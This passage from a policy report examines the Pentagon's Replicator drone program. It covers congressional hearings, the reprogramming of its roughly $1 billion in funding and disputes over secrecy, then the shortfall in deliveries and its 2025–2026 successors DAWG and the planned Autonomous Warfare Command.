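Moulton said he would write to ask the department for a simple chart comparing how fast Ukraine and Replicator got new technology to troops. He added that if Ukraine's economy was a hundredth the size of America's, the United States ought to be a hundred times faster. He also suggested copying Ukraine's practice of placing military personnel inside drone companies, and Greenwalt liked the idea.

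The chart would have been much more useful for comparing times, such as the weeks between a request from the front and a delivery, than for comparing quantities. Ukraine was fighting for survival on its own territory, mostly with small drones that fly a few miles. Scharre later wrote that such short-range drones would have limited use in a war fought mainly at sea and in the air. Ukraine's decentralized buying also left it with a jumble of models that were hard to maintain, which matters less when most are lost within weeks.

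Khanna asked the witnesses what they would want to see after one year. Greenwalt wanted drones in the hands of troops, in useful numbers, with the troops already suggesting improvements. Clark wanted frequent rounds of prototyping, because one or two exercises a year would mean that Replicator was turning out like earlier programs. Scharre wanted developers and troops working closely together to find out how best to use the drones. These were sensible tests of whether the military was learning, but none set a numerical target, so the department could easily have claimed to pass them.

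Khanna assumed that Gallagher would call everyone back a year later, but Gallagher had left the House by then. The closest thing to a follow-up was a hearing that the full committee, not CITI, held on September 16, 2024, in Santa Clara, in Khanna's Silicon Valley district. The transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026).

Replicator was a small part of the discussion. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, asked the five company executives how the initiative was going. Jenkins said that it had a "very, very narrow" focus on explosive weapons for a fight near Taiwan, and guessed that nobody on the panel was part of it. He liked its pace but feared the effort would be wasted without regular funding afterward. His contacts in Ukraine told him that Russian countermeasures could make a new weapon useless within six weeks, so a large purchase might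 be out of date by the time it arrived.

Mark Valentine of Skydio, the largest US maker of small drones, thought Replicator's concept was right but said that its action as a purchasing program had not "met the rhetoric." He estimated that the whole department owned about 5,000 small drones and bought roughly 1,000 a year, while Skydio alone was making more than 1,000 a month. Ukraine was losing 10,000 a month, a rate that would empty the US inventory in about two weeks.

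Valentine had drones to sell, and both his company and Jenkins's seem to have been outside the program. But if his figures are even roughly right, the main limit on small drones by late 2024 was that the department wasn't buying many, not the shortage of factories that Clark had described. The hearing offered much less evidence about what limited the supply of the longer-range systems that a Pacific war would need.

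### How far members examined autonomy

Replicator was a plan to buy autonomous weapons, among other things, but CITI's members spent very little of the October hearing on autonomy. The subject came up when Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked whether technology companies' ethics codes would keep them from helping the military. Scharre thought this had been "more noise than substance," since Google was working with the department again and many start-ups were eager to do the same.

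Clark also said, without being asked, that the department's new rules on autonomous weapons would force Replicator's managers to design complicated command systems so that people had a chance to decide whether a drone used lethal force. "That's not trivial," he said, adding that the software would need updating long after the drones were in the field. Deluzio thanked him and moved on to intellectual property.

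Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before development begins and again before fielding. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. If China jammed the radio links to a thousand Replicator drones, commanders could exercise judgment only before launch, by limiting where the drones go and what they may attack, and no member asked how that would work.

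Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat on CITI, had proposed an amendment to the fiscal year 2024 NDAA that would require a briefing for Congress if the department changed the directive. Section 251 of the final law instead requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change, describe it and explain the reasons. Congress therefore learns of a new policy after it takes effect. The section covers only changes to the directive, so it does not require the Secretary to tell members how officials applied the existing policy to a particular Replicator drone.

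Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, asked the most direct questions in writing after the hearing. He asked whether the department could "fully test and validate the safety and trust of thousands of drones" within two years. Clark said yes, but Greenwalt wrote, "Plain and simple the answer is no."

Clark and Greenwalt disagreed less than their answers suggest. Clark said yes, but only if the department replaced much of the live testing with computer simulations and ran a limited number of real trials to check that the simulations were accurate. He also conceded that testing could be Replicator's biggest challenge, because troops would keep changing how they used the drones. Greenwalt said no because the department couldn't do its usual kind of testing in that time. He wanted troops to judge instead whether a drone was more useful than what they had before.

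McCormick had asked about safety and trust, and the witnesses answered mostly about schedule. Both approaches would save time, but neither witness explained how they would detect a drone that attacked the wrong target. Troops may find a drone very useful in exercises without learning how it behaves when a fishing boat sails into a battle, and a simulation would show this only if someone thought to include the boat.

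He also asked how the department would get different companies' autonomy software to work together. Clark again argued that the government should own the interfaces. Greenwalt said he wasn't sure what the department planned, and recommended a neutral integrator that doesn't sell its own hardware or software.

At the 2024 hearing, Jacobs said that some errors that are acceptable in a commercial product are unacceptable in a weapon, and asked how the department should adapt commercial AI for lethal strikes. One of the executives replied that self-driving cars face a similar standard, because it is unacceptable for a car to hit a pedestrian, and recommended a faster way of buying software. The comparison is limited because a weapon, unlike a car, has to hit some people and not others, while an enemy tries to confuse it.

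## What Replicator cost, what Congress was told and what was delivered

On September 6, 2023, nine days after announcing Replicator, Hicks said it would need no new funding. The department was looking for existing programs it could scale up, according to Defense Daily's *Replicator Initiative To Field Thousands Of Drones Won’t Need New Funding*. *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), a history of the program by Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, reports that her staff had estimated before the launch that the first year would cost about $500 million, and that they expected to request another $500 million for fiscal year 2025.

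"No new funding" therefore meant that the department would not ask Congress for a bigger budget partway through the cycle, but the money would still have to come from something else. In late 2023, Hicks told reporters only that she might need funds for 2025, Roque reported in *Pentagon to pick first Replicator drone tranche by mid-December, though secrecy abound*. On March 11, 2024, she put the total at about $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to Inside Defense.

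### Where the first $500 million came from

The Senate Appropriations Committee had shaped the plan before CITI heard of it. In July 2023 the committee refused to give the department blanket authority to start new programs between budgets. It said the department wasn't fully using the reprogramming authority it had, and that acquisition worked better when the services ran it. Hicks designed Replicator to fit the committee's position, so the services would do the buying and money would move through the usual channels.

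Congress appropriates defense money line by line for stated purposes, and reprogramming moves it from one purpose to another. The department can shift small sums on its own. Above a threshold, it must identify the programs that would gain and lose money and get approval from the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. CITI has no separate vote on these requests.

Hicks's staff looked for "clean sources," the Pentagon's term for less important accounts that were spending too slowly to use all their money. Aditi Kumar, DIU's former principal deputy director, said in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that most of the money came from the services and some from DIU. Hicks also assured Gallagher that she would not take money from the long-range missiles he wanted to protect.

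Congress passed the fiscal year 2024 defense appropriation six months late. Until then, stopgap laws largely froze each budget line at the previous year's level. In February 2024 the department sent Congress a classified spending plan for the first group of systems and asked to reprogram 2023 money to fund most of it. The Senate appropriators canceled the funds the department had offered and appropriated the same money for Replicator in the 2024 act, rather than wait for all four committees to review the request. This was faster, but it bypassed the two Armed Services committees, which would have had to approve an ordinary reprogramming.

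That shortcut probably explains why the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) and the Congressional Research Service give different accounts of the $500 million.

| Account | About $300 million | About $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | The 2024 appropriations act, in support of the reprogramming request | Existing authorities and defense-wide sources |
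| Congressional Research Service | A request to reprogram 2023 money | The 2024 appropriations act |

The $300 million is probably the same money in both versions, since the department requested it as a reprogramming and Congress provided it in the act. The $200 million is harder to match. In the act, Congress acknowledged only "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, and Hicks and Sherman say Congress and the department had agreed to publish a figure below the real one. If the Congressional Research Service relied on that figure, it counted some of the money twice and left out what came from other accounts, and the two errors canceled out. The budget lines are secret, so this is only an inference, but the department's version better fits what Hicks and Sherman describe.

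Funding went no more smoothly in the second year. The department requested about $500 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defense appropriation and instead funded the department through a yearlong stopgap. In July 2025, eight weeks before Replicator's deadline, Congress included $500 million in a separate budget law to prevent delays in delivering attritable autonomous systems. Hicks and Sherman think this money was meant to cover the Replicator request.

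### What $1 billion could buy

The department never published how many systems it planned to field, beyond "multiple thousands." For illustration, $1 billion would work out to $500,000 each for 2,000 systems, or $200,000 each for 5,000. The hardware would have cost less than that on average, because the money also paid for software to command the drones, data libraries and a series of tests. Kumar said thousands of drones would be of little help to a commander who couldn't coordinate them.

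The $1 billion may also leave out part of the cost. For the second group of systems, Hicks required the services and other sponsors to fund everything except the software themselves. DIU also spent some of its enlarged budget on autonomous systems, both inside and outside Replicator.

The only system the department named in May 2024 was the Switchblade 600, an exploding drone that can circle before it strikes. It costs well over $100,000, while Ukraine pays as little as $300 for drones that serve the same purpose, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. A $300 drone lacks the range for the Pacific, but at $100,000 or more apiece, commanders can't afford to lose drones at anything like the rate Ukraine does.

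### Hicks, Beck and the invitations

Gallagher first publicly invited Hicks to testify at CITI's hearing on September 20, 2023, when he asked her to headline the next one. He said CITI was the best place for a serious discussion of Replicator. The October hearing went ahead without her. Inside Defense reported that members said again afterward that they wanted to hear from her and from DIU.

Hicks appears never to have testified to CITI about the program. She and Sherman describe classified sessions with Congress and her assurances to Gallagher, but no CITI hearing. They note that Gallagher held his open hearing before the department could give him a classified briefing. That is a weak excuse, since he had asked a month earlier and Replicator had been public for more than seven weeks.

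The department briefed committees, members and their staff on Replicator in private, and Kumar represented DIU at what Hicks and Sherman call "several dozens" of these briefings. House members' main chance to question someone running the program in public came on February 15, 2024, when Beck appeared before the full committee. Trent Kelly, a Mississippi Republican, asked whether the department had chosen systems that troops already had or ones they hadn't used yet. "All of the above," Beck answered, according to Defense Daily. He said the deadline "is not moving" because China wasn't moving its own timeline, and that the department had sent Congress its reprogramming request.

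Beck's answer was accurate but not much use for judging the schedule. Whether Replicator could finish on time depended largely on what share of its drones were already in production. Those might need only a larger order, while new ones might still need testing, a factory and suppliers.

### The argument over secrecy

The department wanted China to know that thousands of drones were coming, and roughly when, but not which ones. Hicks and Sherman argue that the announcement would help deter an attack and prompt industry to act, while details would help China steal designs and prepare defenses. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television ran a segment on Replicator featuring a hologram of Hicks. The department also worried that hackers would target any company it named, so it checked each company's cyber defenses first.

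Some of the silence had other causes. DIU had no authority to classify information, and officials, led by another Pentagon office, didn't finish a guide to what was secret until spring 2024. For ordinary budget reasons unrelated to China, Hicks also avoided mentioning one possible source of money, a $1 billion fund that House appropriators wanted DIU to manage. Senate appropriators disliked funds of that kind, and she thought linking this one to Replicator might kill it.

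By September 2025 the department had confirmed four systems: the Switchblade 600, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater drone, was reportedly a fifth. Seven companies were supplying software. More than 30 companies had won awards as of November 2024, so most of the program was still not public.

In August 2024 Hicks complained that lawmakers were paying Replicator disproportionate attention, according to Aviation Week's *Hicks*. She had a point about its size, since $500 million a year is less than 0.1% of the defense budget. But members were bound to ask about Replicator because she had also presented it as a way to change how the whole department works and had set a public deadline for it.

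Some members, however, said they had trouble getting information, and asked for briefings on the systems and how troops would use them. The Congressional Research Service warned that a lack of information, even in classified form, could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analyzed the plan's costs and capabilities. Members could be dissatisfied despite dozens of briefings, partly because many of the answers didn't exist at first. Hicks had announced the program before anyone had picked the systems, and she didn't approve the first group until December 2023.

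The department had a strong case for keeping the designs secret but a weak one for withholding the total cost. China would have learned very little from a single dollar figure about which drones to expect, and members needed that figure to judge what the department was giving up to fund Replicator. Hicks and Sherman concede that providing an overall figure and a funding strategy earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

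In July 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General began examining how effectively the services and DIU had selected systems to meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs, according to its *Project Announcement* (2024). It issued the resulting report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), on September 2, 2025, less than a week after Replicator's two years ended. The report is classified and has no redacted version, so its conclusions about whether the department chose well are not public. Its title refers only to the first group of systems.

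### What had arrived by August 2025

The first Replicator deliveries came in May 2024. That December, Kumar said the department was "in good shape" to provide multiple thousands of systems by July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit told the House Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces that Replicator had made "enormous strides to field multiple thousands" of systems by that summer. Hegseth used almost the same words before Congress in June. A member could easily have concluded that thousands of drones had arrived, though neither the unit nor Hegseth quite said so.

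T.S. Allen, who had run Replicator 1 at DIU until early that summer, gave a clearer account at Brookings on August 21. He said the team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left and had "thousands more on contract" that were still in production. "I count that as a win and sort of mission accomplished," he said. But Hicks had promised to field thousands of systems, not just order them, so delivering hundreds clearly fell short.

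The evidence that the total was still in the hundreds at the deadline is weaker. Allen was describing the total about two months earlier, and the Congressional Research Service's figure comes from one former defense official, who may well have been Allen. The Washington Times (2025), which interviewed a dozen people, also concluded that the program "seems to have fielded only hundreds" by the target date, but the exact number is classified. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, say they don't know whether the department met the goal in time. If it did, it had to deliver far more in the last two months or so than in the previous year, and officials would have had strong reason to announce it.

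The drones that did arrive seem to have mattered to the troops who got them. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over his unit. A year later he had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and counted them among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what was wrong with the drones. Allen thought land forces probably needed ten times what Replicator delivered. He expected Replicator's most important effect to be at sea, where it helped the Navy find new suppliers of uncrewed boats.

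### Why it fell short, and whether that was the point

The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Responsible Statecraft, that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantities needed. Some were unfinished, or only concepts, when the Defense Department selected them. The department also had trouble finding software that could control large numbers of different drones, even though it had spent heavily on this.

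Kumar had a different explanation for the unfinished systems. She said the department had deliberately bet on some new products alongside those ready for production, knowing that some companies might not reach hundreds or thousands of units in time. That approach is reasonable for building an industry but risky when the deadline is two years. Beck's "all of the above" had given the committee little idea how large the bets were.

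People interviewed by The Washington Times offered other reasons. Several people in industry said the normal purchasing system made it very hard to get from a contract to a fielded weapon in two years, much as Greenwalt had told CITI. Others blamed DIU for favoring newcomers with only prototypes to sell. One former official said the Trump administration at first treated Replicator as a low priority because it was a Biden program, and another said DIU had to buy drones itself when the services cut their purchases. Most of the sources were anonymous and many had a stake in who was blamed, so it's hard to rank these explanations.

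Replicator's defenders say drones were only part of its purpose. Beck said DIU had also been helping the department "build the muscle" to deliver new weapons repeatedly and on a larger scale. Some evidence supports this. Confirming that a weapon meets a military need and choosing what to buy can take one to two years, because the offices involved do their reviews one after another. Hicks had them work in parallel and sometimes settle a question on a single secure call. They finished the first round in about three months.

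But faster selection doesn't help much if production is slow, and the new habits may not last. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* (2025) left open whether the department could repeat the process. The Pentagon told The Washington Times in November 2025 that Replicator was not a template for Hegseth's acquisition reforms. It called the program one of many examples of officials going around the existing system, which Hegseth wanted to replace. Replicator's former leaders see his emphasis on speed and volume as a continuation of their work, but similar goals don't prove that Replicator led to the reforms.

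### The successors and the $54.6 billion request

Hegseth split the program in August 2025. Replicator 2's resources went to a new counter-drone organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. Replicator 1 went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), initially under Lieutenant General Francis Donovan. Some insiders feared that putting Replicator 1 under Special Operations Command would make it less useful to the rest of the military. Others thought the command was good at developing new weapons quickly, and said Replicator was always going to leave DIU.

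DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the department requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion, part of a $350 billion defense package, depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need.

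Jay Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that reconciliation would give the department more flexibility over when to spend the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. DAWG would use research money to buy and improve systems in stages, and an Air Force general said DAWG would not typically buy a large lot of any one thing. Replicator had been an attempt to get a few systems into mass production. DAWG's plan was less likely to fill warehouses with outdated drones, but it also gave Congress fewer fixed quantities to check.

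The dispute over secrecy continued. Defense Daily reported that Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee objected when the Pentagon classified its plans for spending reconciliation money, and warned of a "slush fund."

The House committees stuck to the regular budget. On June 4, 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved its 2027 NDAA 44 to 12 without the $350 billion, MeriTalk reported. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force in its spending bill. After the November elections, leading Senate Democrats said a defense reconciliation bill could not pass before the new Congress, Defense Daily reported. Democrats will control the House in the new Congress. Without that bill, DAWG would get about $1 billion under the House plan, which is more than four times its 2026 budget and as much as Hicks planned for Replicator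 over two years, but less than 2% of the request.

Hegseth reorganized again in July 2026, while Congress was considering the money. He put nearly all uncrewed programs under one portfolio manager who reports to the Deputy Secretary, and made DAWG and the counter-drone task force deputy offices under that manager, according to Breaking Defense (2026). DIU remained the main point of contact for companies, but the new manager can give orders that DIU never could. Hicks had left the services in charge of buying, partly to satisfy Senate appropriators and partly because she thought a central office would not change the services' habits.

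On September 30 Hegseth announced a still larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" that would both buy and use drones. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth chose Owen West, then DIU's director, and a senior Navy SEAL to lead the preparations, called Project Agincourt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command. The department wants the command in place by October 1, 2027. Unlike Replicator, the command needs new legislation, so Congress can set conditions before it starts.
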